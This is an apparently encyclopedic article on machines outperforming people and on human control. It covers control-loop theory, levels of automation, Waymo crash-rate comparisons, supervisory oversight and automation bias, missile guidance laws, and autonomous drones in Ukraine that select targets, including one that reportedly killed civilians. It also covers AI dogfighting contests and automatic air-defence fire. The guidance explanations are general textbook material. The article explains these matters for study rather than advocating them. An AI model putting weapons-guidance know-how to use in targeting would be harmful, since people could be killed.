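# Machines that outperform people at guiding, steering and building, and what this means for human control

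## Outperforming a person, and staying in control of the machine

Automation means that a machine does work a person used to do. It began with physical labour and has spread to work that once required training and judgement: machines guide missiles, steer spacecraft, assemble other machines and write a growing share of the software behind artificial intelligence (AI). Some also have a degree of autonomy, the ability to choose their own actions towards a goal for some time without instructions. Machines now outperform people at a number of these tasks. Engineers, psychologists and lawyers have studied for decades how this affects human control, including whether people can still direct a machine that does the work better than they do.

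### The control loop and its four functions

Machines that steer or regulate something use a control loop, in which they repeatedly measure a state, compare it with a goal and act to reduce the difference. In a car's cruise control, for example, the driver sets 100 km/h and a sensor reads 97. The controller calculates the difference and opens the throttle a little, the car gains speed, and the cycle repeats many times a second. In the simplest version, the extra throttle u is proportional to the difference, u = K(r − y), where r is the set speed, y the measured speed and K a number that the designer picks. A small K lets the car slow down on every hill, while a large K makes it overshoot the set speed and then oscillate around it, because the wheels respond to the throttle with a lag. A person can do the same job by watching the speedometer and working the pedal, but more slowly and less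 evenly, and with lapses.

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divide the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each one separately. Cruise control performs all four for speed but leaves steering entirely to the driver. A lane-departure warning system gathers and analyses information, but the driver decides what to do and steers.

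The same paper set out a ten-level scale for the function of deciding. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, then recommends one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the person, at level 8 it informs them only if asked, and at level 9 only if its program determines that it should. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person. A car may be at level 4 for choosing a route and close to level 10 for emergency braking, so no single level describes how automated the car is.

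In a 1951 report on air traffic control, the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a famous list to help decide which functions should go to machines. They judged people better at six things: detecting very faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a rule), and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at five: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, repeating routine tasks, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively and calculating, and doing many things at once.

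Since then, machines have clearly overtaken people at long-term storage, and at detecting faint signals wherever engineers can build a sensor for the purpose. They overtook people later and less completely at perceiving patterns. A driverless car has to pick out a cyclist in traffic at dusk, and the crash figures below suggest that it usually does. Induction is harder to classify, because a program that learns from examples infers rules from cases but may need vastly more cases than a child would. Whether machines are now better at improvisation and judgement remains in dispute. People have not regained the advantage in any of the five abilities that the list assigned to machines.

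The list treats each ability as something that one side has more of, but "better" can mean several things. A machine may be faster. It may be more accurate on average, though its worst mistakes could still be severe. A fleet of cars running one program can repeat the same fault in every car, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes one at a time. A machine may also be no more accurate than a person but cheaper, or able to work all night. Each of these advantages holds only under certain conditions. Basic cruise control keeps a steadier speed than a driver does on a clear motorway, but it is dangerous behind a queue of stopped cars.

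### A worked comparison: driverless cars

Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. Its cars belong to Level 4 on a separate scale kept by SAE International, an engineering standards body: the automation does all the driving, without supervision, under certain conditions. The latest comparison with human drivers in a peer-reviewed journal comes from the company's own researchers. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. Waymo has since carried the same method forward to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, with these results:

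| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human baseline, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The differences depend heavily on the human column. The researchers built it from police-reported crashes and vehicle mileage in the counties where the cars run. They included only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo used, excluding freeways, and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The human injury rate varies widely by location, from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. They also counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Waymo's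 own count is of vehicles, so comparing it with a human count of crashes would have made its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

The researchers raised the human injury figure, which favours Waymo, because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the baseline would fall to roughly 2.6 and Waymo's advantage to about 74%, which is still large. The top row of the table is less reliable because its rate of 0.01 per million miles represents about three crashes. It also combines deaths with serious injuries and omits any crash whose police report the company could not obtain in time. Two more crashes of this severity would lower the 95% advantage to about 91%.

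The baseline has other limitations. It does not adjust for time of day, and the cities have little snow. More important for whether the cars outperform people, it covers every local driver, including the drunk, drowsy and distracted. Waymo uses a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the danger to judge how well its cars avoid collisions. But nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate. The comparison shows an improvement on current traffic, but not how the cars would compare with a sober, attentive driver.

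The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) checked Waymo's record independently in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read the crash reports that operators must file with the federal government and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), and 64 of those involved Waymo cars without a driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers had in the same places, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The results differed widely by city: 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports 90% fewer in San Francisco, but that figure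 covers only injury crashes and a longer period.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo ran no driverless cars on freeways in the years studied, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Driverless cars also often travel empty, so a crash can't injure anyone inside them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of the driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured someone, against 66% of the human ones. When only occupied driverless cars were counted, the driverless figure rose to 44%. Empty cars therefore explain about 42% of the gap in severity, but they do not explain why driverless cars crash less often.

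The advantage is also greatest where the car's own control loop determines whether it crashes. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. All these rates are for one company. Other operators do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot tell how often their cars crash.

### Tasks and jobs

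A taxi driver's job involves more than driving safely. Somebody also has to clean the car, charge it and fetch it when it cannot go on. In federal crash files, Jang counted 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle was, although the automated car was more often stationary when they collided. Fleet operators send a tow truck for any car that cannot resume driving by itself, whatever the damage.

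In other occupations, people keep their jobs but now check a machine's work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check the marks that an AI system had awarded to student answers, a kind of task they had previously done themselves. Many checked every answer in turn, which they found frustrating and ineffective. Drawing on earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, the study lists four things that an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, self-control (which a tired or drunk overseer lacks), and the will to do the job properly. When a machine outperforms its overseer, the knowledge is the hardest of these to secure. Harm from automation bias can then go unnoticed. This bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to assume that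 nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, despite other evidence.

### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control. A person sets goals and limits, watches, and steps in, while a machine runs the control loop. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) note in *Humanwashing* that Sheridan and his co-authors distinguished it from direct teleoperation, in which a person operates a distant machine move by move. The two can look alike from outside. Cruise, another robotaxi company, listed a remote operator in its crash reports for cars with no driver on board, and Jang points out that such an operator may have been steering.

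When a person is in the loop, nothing happens until that person acts or approves. A person on the loop watches a machine that acts by itself, and can stop it or override it, which means replacing its choice with another. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the difference is causal. A person in the loop is necessary to every output, while a person on the loop can only correct a process that would produce outputs without them. On the ten-level scale, the change comes between level 5, where the person approves, and level 6, where the person may veto, though the numbering makes it look like just one more small step. If the operator faints, the machine stops at level 5 but proceeds at level 6.

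A driver can have different kinds of control over different functions of the same car. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm lane changes, which puts the driver in the loop, and picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, which puts the driver on the loop. The car also brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could intervene, so the driver can influence the braking only in advance, by adjusting how sensitive the brakes are. Baum and Laux count this as a third, anticipatory way of being on the loop. The other two are correcting decisions in real time and periodically reviewing records. A review can improve later decisions but comes too late to change the one already made.

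Reviewing records can be discouraging work. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they read an AI learning assistant's conversations with students and commented on its answers. Even after the researchers improved the interface, the tutors remained unsure whether their comments changed anything. The study was small and covered one course, but their doubt was reasonable because the comments went into the assistant only once. Requiring a person's approval may not solve the problem either. Faas and colleagues also note that someone who routinely approves everything provides no oversight, even though nothing can proceed without their approval.

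Wilson and colleagues object to the term "human in the loop". A robot's sensors send information to its controller, which sends instructions back to the motors, so there is a real loop for a person to join. A program that scores loan applications, for example, has no such return path, so the term may reassure people without describing what the human does. The complaint about loose usage is fair, but Baum and Laux's test still applies, because asking whether an output would appear without the person doesn't require a loop.

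### Three things called control

Part of the confusion comes from the word "control", which can mean carrying out a task, choosing its goal, or being able to stop or replace the machine that does it. With cruise control, the machine works the throttle, while the driver picks the speed and can brake. A robotaxi divides control among more parties. Software does the driving, the passenger chooses the destination, the company decides which version of the software to put on the road, and the federal regulator can investigate and take corrective action. Crash rates measure only how well the software drives. A lower crash rate is not evidence that the car has taken over the choice of destination, or that anyone could stop the fleet in time.

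Handing over the execution can still weaken people's ability to judge when to step in and their power to replace the machine. A driver who no longer steers may lose the skill or attention needed for that judgement, and some machines act too quickly for a person to judge at all. Meaningful human control requires that a machine's behaviour respond to human reasons and be traceable to a responsible person, so a stop button alone is not enough. The power to replace a machine also depends on having an alternative. If a city had no taxi drivers left, switching off its robotaxis would leave it without taxis.

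## Guiding missiles, drones and fighter aircraft

Weapons engineers automated steering long before carmakers did, because a missile crosses a battlefield in seconds and a person has little time to correct its course. A guided missile, unlike an unguided rocket, can change course after launch, either by itself or on an operator's instructions (Palumbo, 2010, *Guest Editor’s Introduction*). Over three generations of anti-tank missiles, the operator's role in guidance shrank to choosing the target. Small attack drones in Ukraine have since gone through much the same sequence in a few years.

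### From the joystick to homing

The gunner steered first-generation anti-tank missiles, such as the French SS.11 and the Soviet Sagger, by hand. He watched the gap between the missile and the tank and corrected it with a small joystick, which sent signals to the missile along a thin wire. The stick changed the missile's direction, so the missile kept moving sideways after he let go, and he had to start steering back before it reached the line to the tank. Beginners steered back too late, and the missile swung from side to side, much as a car's speed swings around the set speed when its cruise control has too large a K.

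Reaction time made the job harder. Suppose the gunner needs 0.3 seconds to notice a change and respond, and a vehicle crosses his view at 10 metres a second. The vehicle moves 3 metres, roughly the width of a tank, before he starts to correct. He can learn to aim ahead of a vehicle that holds a steady course, but if the driver brakes, that lead is wrong, and the gunner needs another 0.3 seconds to respond. Practice doesn't remove this delay. An electronic controller also has delays, but if it responds in a hundredth of a second, the vehicle moves only 10 centimetres before it does.

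The second generation, such as the American TOW, made the gunner's job easier with what engineers call semi-automatic guidance. He keeps a sight on the target while a sensor on the launcher follows a light source on the missile's tail. A computer measures how far the missile has strayed from the line of sight and sends it corrections. The gunner's slowness still matters, because if his sight lags 3 metres behind the vehicle, the missile does too. But people can follow a moving object quite smoothly, and he no longer has to predict how the missile will respond to a joystick. He still has to stay in place and keep aiming until it hits, possibly under fire.

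Third-generation missiles also track the target with their own sensors, which is called homing. The gunner of an American Javelin picks out a vehicle, locks the missile's infrared sensor onto it, fires, and can then take cover. Palumbo calls the accuracy of homing unsurpassed by any other form of guidance, since the sensor's information improves as the missile approaches the target. When a gunner tracks the target from the launcher instead, the same small error in angle produces a wider miss the farther away the target is.

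Most of these missiles can steer by a rule that engineers call proportional navigation: turn in proportion to how fast the line to the target rotates. For movement in a flat plane, Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010), in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance*, write it as

a = N · V · λ̇

where a is the sideways acceleration that the missile should produce, N is a constant, V is the speed at which the gap is closing, and λ̇ is the rate at which the line of sight turns. Sailors use the same geometry to avoid accidents. If another ship gets nearer but stays on the same compass bearing, the two will collide. The missile turns until the bearing stops changing, and so it heads for a point in front of the target without anyone having to work out where that point is. If the target brakes, the line begins to rotate and the missile responds. This is the cruise-control formula again, with zero rotation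 as the set value.

The rule has lasted more than fifty years, which Palumbo and colleagues attribute to its simplicity and reliability. It needs little information about how the target is moving, and spacecraft can use versions of it to meet in orbit. But the basic derivation assumes that the missile responds instantly, which no real missile does. By the mid-1970s, designers were worried that very agile aircraft and fast missiles would defeat it, so they developed more elaborate rules, none of which gave steering back to the operator.

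How much control the operator keeps after launch depends on the type of sensor. A passive sensor detects heat or radio waves coming from the target. An active sensor sends out its own signal and detects the reflection, which, according to Palumbo, makes the missile self-sufficient once it has locked on. A semi-active missile follows the reflection of a beam that someone else points at the target, for example from the launching aircraft or a position nearby. Whoever points the beam is largely responsible for selecting the target for as long as the missile needs the beam.

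The gunner with the joystick was the least accurate of the three, but he could steer the missile into the ground if he saw at the last moment that he had chosen the wrong target. A Javelin gunner cannot correct a mistake after he fires. Some homing missiles keep a data link that lets an operator abort the attack or pick another target in flight, but the link adds to the missile's cost and an enemy may be able to jam it. In Ukraine, jamming became so heavy that it changed whether a person or a machine did the steering.

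### Automatic final approach in Ukraine

Cheap first-person-view drones brought back steering by hand. The pilot sees through the drone's camera and flies it into the target, controlling its tilt, turn and throttle throughout. The most-quoted evidence on what happens when software takes over is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. According to the paper, pilots contend with jamming, hills that block the radio signal, fatigue, and a signal delay of two to three seconds. With that delay, the vehicle in the earlier example would move 20 to 30 metres before the pilot's correction reached the drone. The figure probably describes bad connections,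 since nobody could fly such a sensitive aircraft with that delay for long. Even so, pilots with faster reactions would not have solved the problem, because the delay is in the signal.

Ukrainian forces call the remedy last-mile navigation. The pilot flies the drone to within sight of the target and confirms it. Software then locks on and flies the rest of the way. For NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026), a reporter watched The Fourth Law, a company that makes such drones, demonstrate one in a field outside Kyiv. The pilot selected a moving car, saw a red flash that meant the drone had locked on, and let go of the control stick. The drone followed the car by itself. In combat, the software takes over for the last 500 metres. Expensive missiles had done something similar for decades, but The Fourth Law's module cost about $50 to $100 when CSIS visited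 the company.

CSIS reports that drone strikes succeed about 10 to 20% of the time under manual control and about 70 to 80% with autonomous navigation. It calls this a gain of "three to four times", but its ranges imply 3.5 to 8 times. Those manual figures are for ordinary pilots, and the software helps novices far more than experts. Operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap drones succeed 10 to 15% of the time, but that highly skilled operators reach 30 to 50%. The software does only about 1.4 to 2.7 times as well as those skilled operators.

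These rates are estimates from interviews, not measurements from a trial. CSIS relies on the agreement of several people from different military organisations and companies, some of which sell the software. It doesn't give the number of launches, the period covered or a breakdown by type of target. CSIS also reports that forces now need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate expressed differently, since a 12% success rate means an average of just over eight attempts per hit.

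"Success" was also a fairly loose standard. The drone had to strike within what operators call a "reasonable impact radius", meaning it would probably hit a tank or a trench, but not necessarily where it would do much damage. One widely used system can disable a tank but cannot reliably aim at its weakest part. If the connection holds, the pilot may still improve on the machine's aim by nudging the drone towards a better spot in the final seconds.

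It is also unclear which flights the percentages include. Software can take over only once a drone is within sight of a target. If the higher figure covers only drones that got that far, while the lower one covers every drone that took off, much of the improvement would come from the difference in which flights were counted. The Waymo researchers could avoid a similar mismatch because they had the underlying records.

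CSIS does not separate how much of the gain comes from resisting jamming and how much from better steering, but its other details allow a rough guess. Portable Russian jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment. A drone that locks on from 500 metres away can cross that zone without a signal, whereas a hand-flown one loses its signal just when precision matters most. This suggests that resistance to jamming is the main source of the gain. But skilled pilots do three or four times as well as most others in the same war, so jamming cannot explain every failure. Part of their advantage may come from choosing better routes and moments to attack. The software probably helps all pilots when the signal is lost, but makes up for poor flying mainly among the less skilled.

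A fairer test would compare the software with pilots whose signals nobody could jam. Both armies now use drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands and lets a person steer to the end. No published figures compare the two kinds of drone under the same conditions, but the armies' preferences are some evidence. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes how both sides, after having trouble with automatic guidance in 2024 and early 2025, put their effort into cable-guided drones instead, choosing a secure connection over a better pilot.

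The institute's report appeared three months after CSIS's and is much less enthusiastic. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested machine vision for almost two years called it "raw" and said it worked poorly on the small drones in use at the front. His drones had trouble homing on moving targets, and their cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away, while CSIS gives an average recognition distance of 1 kilometre in combat. Footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3 locking onto an armoured vehicle and then veering into a pile of debris at the last moment.

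These accounts may describe different products, and the technology changes monthly, so assessments of it can differ widely. The disagreement is still a good reason to treat 70 to 80% as the success rate of a good system in favorable conditions. Ukraine bought nearly 2 million drones in 2024, but only 10,000 of them, about 0.5%, had AI features, so there was little experience on which to base an average. By October 2026, according to NPR, dozens of Ukrainian units were using the drone made by just one company, The Fourth Law, but no comparable success rate has been reported.

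Some drones still rely on a person for the last part of the flight. One is the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone reportedly behind up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. Software can follow parts of the long, monotonous route, which for drones of this kind often has more than 1,000 waypoints, but a person steers most of the final approach. The operator receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages that sets out the mission minute by minute, and has to bring the drone in against the wind and around pipes and other structures from more than 1,250 kilometres away.

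Automatic steering also lets people with little training become pilots. Learning the automated functions takes between 30 minutes and a day, while learning manual control takes many hours of flying. This is a large part of the appeal for an army short of people. But if the software fails, many of the new operators may lack the skill to complete the attack by hand, even though they still have the authority to take over.

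### Whether people still choose the targets

In autumn 2026, Ukrainian operators generally still choose the targets. The head of The Fourth Law's test team told NPR that humans select the target. UA.News' *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* describes a rival product that homes by itself only after the operator has confirmed the attack. Officials at a press event organised by the Ukrainian embassy in June said government policy requires a person to take part in identifying and confirming a target. These manufacturers and officials have reasons to reassure people, but their statements agree with one another and with how the products work.

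CSIS describes the arrangement as human-in-the-loop because operators can override autonomous functions, but under Baum and Laux's distinction, being able to override puts a person on the loop. The pilot is in the loop when choosing the target, because the drone does not attack until the pilot has chosen one. During the final approach, the pilot is on the loop as long as the signal holds. If jamming cuts the signal after lock-on, the attack continues with the pilot neither in nor on the loop.

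Confirming a target is also a narrower task than finding one. The Kolibri's software detects vehicles and draws rectangles around them, including, its maker says, targets that the pilot might otherwise miss. The pilot then starts from what the software has marked, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. Automation bias can lead the pilot to mistake a marked tractor for a military vehicle or to overlook a hidden gun that the software has not marked. CSIS says such software can see through decoys and camouflage, but also lists decoys among its unsolved problems. Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to the Ukrainian agency UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026).

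There are exceptions in which no person chose what a drone hit. The first to attract wide attention was a Ukrainian test in 2024 that became public in June 2026. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, founder of the drone company Aero Center, said that ten quadcopters flew 3 to 5 kilometres to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar and searched it in a "Terminator" mode, attacking whatever their software recognised. The operators saw no video and could not intervene. Piloted drones later found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, according to *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, the Ukrainian news site Главком's summary of a New Scientist report.

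Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the attack as unconfirmed because no video of it exists and the account comes from Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones. He said the drones had not been used more widely because the defence ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack, but that officials and manufacturers were discussing relaxing the ban. An officer from a drone regiment that was not involved in the test said his unit always keeps an operator in the loop.

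Russia may have gone further. In May 2025 a Ukrainian electronic-warfare specialist described a Russian drone that reportedly finds, classifies and selects its own targets, with no operator to authorise the strike. The Institute for the Study of War relayed his estimate that Russian forces were launching 30 to 50 of them a day, in groups of two to six. If he was right, Russia was routinely using drones that select their own targets a year before the Ukrainian test made headlines. However, the information comes from Russia's enemy, and the institute noted that the groups were test configurations.

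The best-documented Russian case is a strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, which killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian investigators and outside experts examined the wreckage. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* (2026), drawing on reporting by The New York Times, explains that the drone lacked the components for remote piloting and carried a computer able to analyse images. Its operators had programmed it to fly towards the area, and the software reportedly picked the object to hit. The missing parts are stronger evidence of this than any description of the drone's abilities, because nobody could have chosen the petrol station during the flight without a link to the drone. It is harder to tell from them whether the software mistook the petrol station for something else.

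People in these cases still chose the area, the time and the kinds of object that the software would look for. But an area can contain soldiers at one moment and a student buying petrol at the next, and whoever launched the drone could not see who was there. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) treats both attacks as evidence that existing law does not adequately cover this kind of warfare. It was written as governments prepared to decide in Geneva whether to negotiate a treaty.

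A pilot can choose a drone's target before lock-on, but jamming can prevent this, which gives an army a stronger reason than speed to let the machine choose. Russian forces often jam along the whole front line and not only around the target, so the signal may fail before the pilot has seen anything to lock onto. Automatic steering is no use then, and the army must find another way to keep the connection, lose the drone, or let it look for a target by itself. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, made the argument for speed to NPR. He said machines decide in microseconds, while human control takes "minutes, hours and sometimes days", so a side that refuses to automate decisions will lose to one that does. Speed matters less than he suggests in the attacks his own drones make. The pilot in the demonstration picked the car during the approach, and this did not delay the software.

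McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will eliminate human targeting. Anthony King, a British researcher at the University of Exeter, is less sure that they favour the machine, because he thinks keeping a person in control is also more effective at this stage of the war. Fibre-optic cable partly supports his view, because it defeats jamming while leaving the decision to the pilot. But it limits how far and how freely a drone can fly, so it does not remove the incentive everywhere.

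### Contests with human pilots

A contest in which both sides fly the same aircraft gives a cleaner comparison of humans and machines than combat does. The first such contest to receive much notice was AlphaDogfight, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held in August 2020. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s at close range with guns only. The winning program, from a small company called Heron Systems, then fought an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, and won 5–0.

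The score exaggerates how much better the program was as a pilot. The simulator gave it the exact position and speed of both aircraft at every moment, while the man had to find his opponent through the headset and judge its movements by eye. The program also made repeated head-on gun attacks. The Air Force forbids these in training because of the risk of collision, and a pilot who has spent years obeying that rule will not expect them. The program could exploit this because it had no life to risk. However, the simulation removed one advantage a machine would have in a real fight, since the man was spared the crushing forces of a tight turn. Still, because the program had perfect information, the contest mainly tested manoeuvring and aiming, and not finding the enemy, which a real aircraft would have to do first.

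Swift, a racing drone built by researchers at the University of Zurich and Intel, had to rely on its own sensors to see the course. In races the researchers reported in 2023, it flew three laps of an indoor course with seven gates against three human champions, one at a time, using identical drones. It won 15 of 25 races: 5 of 9 against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, half a second faster than the best human time. It lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower.

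Swift and the human pilots had slightly different information. Swift's onboard sensor measured the drone's rotation and acceleration, which the pilots could not feel from the ground. Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn sensor readings into a command, while an expert pilot took roughly 220. At 90 kilometres an hour, a drone travels 4.5 metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. The pilots had the better camera, with 120 images a second to Swift's 30. They also had a week to practise on the course, while Swift had trained on a simulated copy of it. Swift had no information on whether it was winning, so it flew at full speed even when a cautious lap would have been enough. A change in the lighting might also have disrupted its flight. A person who clips a gate can often recover and carry on, which Swift had not been trained to do.

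In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat 13 other autonomous teams in Abu Dhabi, then won a knockout tournament against human pilots, including three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. It reached 95.8 kilometres an hour using one forward-facing camera, a motion sensor and an onboard computer. The race took place on a course designed by a competition organiser, rather than in the builders' own laboratory. It was fairer than Swift's races, although the drone still had the advantages of a motion sensor and a short reaction time. A knockout is also a less reliable measure than a series of 25 races, since one clipped gate can eliminate the faster pilot. In both contests the gates stayed still, whereas a drone in Ukraine has to find a target that may be moving, hidden or a painted plywood decoy.

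Such programs have also flown real fighter aircraft. The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for tests. Programs trained by machine learning first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 one flew it in close-range mock combat against an F-16 flown by a person. The aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other. Unlike the winner of AlphaDogfight, the program had to obey the safety rules that human pilots follow in training. The Air Force did not say who won, but it said that the two safety pilots on board, who could take over at any time, had not needed to do so during the dogfights.

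## The decision to fire

Steering a weapon and deciding to use it are separate functions, and the software on Ukraine's drones usually handles only the steering. Engineers had automated the decision to fire in air defence by the early 1980s, because an incoming missile can leave too little time for anyone to approve a shot.

### How long a crew has

The curve of the Earth hides a sea-skimming missile from a ship's radar until the missile comes over the horizon. If the radar is 16 metres above the water and the missile flies at a height of 5 metres, the radar first picks it up at about 25 kilometres. The missile then reaches the ship in about 83 seconds if it flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, or in about 28 seconds at 900 metres a second.

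The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. Suppose they want to stop the missile at least 5 kilometres out, because wreckage from a closer hit can still strike the ship. Suppose also that it takes 8 seconds to confirm that the radar has found a real object, 8 seconds to identify it, and 8 seconds for the defending missile to fly out. These are round numbers for illustration. Whatever remains is the time a person has to approve the shot:

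approval time = (25 km − 5 km) / speed − 24 seconds

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time until it is 5 km away | 67 s | 22 s |
| Detection | 8 s | 8 s |
| Identification | 8 s | 8 s |
| Flight of the defending missile | 8 s | 8 s |
| Left for approval | 43 s | −2 s |

Tripling the missile's speed leaves no time for approval, because the other steps take as long as before. Engineers can recover some of that time by automating the earlier functions. If detection and identification take 2 seconds each, a person has about 10 seconds to approve a shot at the faster missile. That is enough time to press a button but hardly enough to check anything, and if four missiles arrive together, the person has to divide those 10 seconds among them. Detecting the missile farther away helps more. If an aircraft spots the same missile 100 kilometres out and passes on its position,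 the crew has about 80 seconds, even with the slower detection and identification, as long as the radio link works.

Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, told the Center for Public Integrity that people cannot keep up with war at machine speed and have to delegate to machines. Warning times support this claim for fast, low missiles, but much less for aircraft, which are usually slower and, when they fly high, visible from much farther away. The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down in 1988 had been on the ship's radar for seven minutes.

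### What operators see and can stop

Phalanx, a six-barrelled gun, is a ship's last defence against missiles. One radar searches for targets, and the gun opens fire at 75 rounds a second when a target's movement matches a pattern in a stored library of threats. A second radar follows the bullets so the computer can correct the aim. The gun starts tracking a missile about two miles away, which leaves 11 seconds to stop the slower missile in the example and less than 4 to stop the faster one.

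Nobody can usefully approve a shot in that time, so the crew decide beforehand, by choosing whether to put the gun in automatic mode. In that mode Phalanx is an autonomous weapon, which means that once a person has activated it, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. The crew can also block it from shooting. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), one of the two Phalanx guns on the Vincennes was in automatic mode that day with "hold fire" on, and the other was out of order.

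Aegis, the larger system on American cruisers and destroyers, combines a long-range radar, missiles, and computers that track many objects at once. Broadly, a crew can use it for advice, let it prepare shots for a person to approve, or let it fire by itself at anything that meets conditions they entered in advance. On the Vincennes, senior officers watched four large screens that showed each object as a symbol on a map, while operators had a small text display that listed an object's speed, height and other details. Aegis did not identify what type of aircraft a symbol represented. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the inquiry that this was still a matter for human judgement. The crew had also kept the firing decision for themselves. An operator pressed a button to authorise it, and the captain turned a key.

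Patriot, the US Army's land-based system, has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorise each shot (level 5 on the ten-level scale). In automatic mode, the system fires unless someone halts it (level 6). Operators can also abort a missile in flight. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an Army engineering psychologist. He describes the automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points where an operator can influence how the computer chooses and attacks targets.

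The Army took the logic of Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly there, but Patriot has to watch lower, much more crowded airspace. Early studies that Hawley worked on found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the first guidance to crews was not to use it. The Army came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles that came in too fast for people to manage each step.

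MIT Technology Review explains that a Patriot control station shows its operator the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. If the computers have mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, the operator sees a missile icon.

The following cases all required people to judge a warning of this kind:

| | Tornado, 2003 | Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Soviet missile warning, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
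| What the system reported | A missile heading for the battery | A climbing aircraft with a civilian code, and one stray military code | Five American missiles |
| What people did | Fired | Fired | Reported a false alarm |
| How long they had | About 1 minute | About 4 minutes after the captain learned of it, under 1 at the end | About 5 minutes |
| What they knew from elsewhere | Very little | Intelligence warnings, an airline timetable, a gun battle under way | How a real attack would probably begin |

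### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

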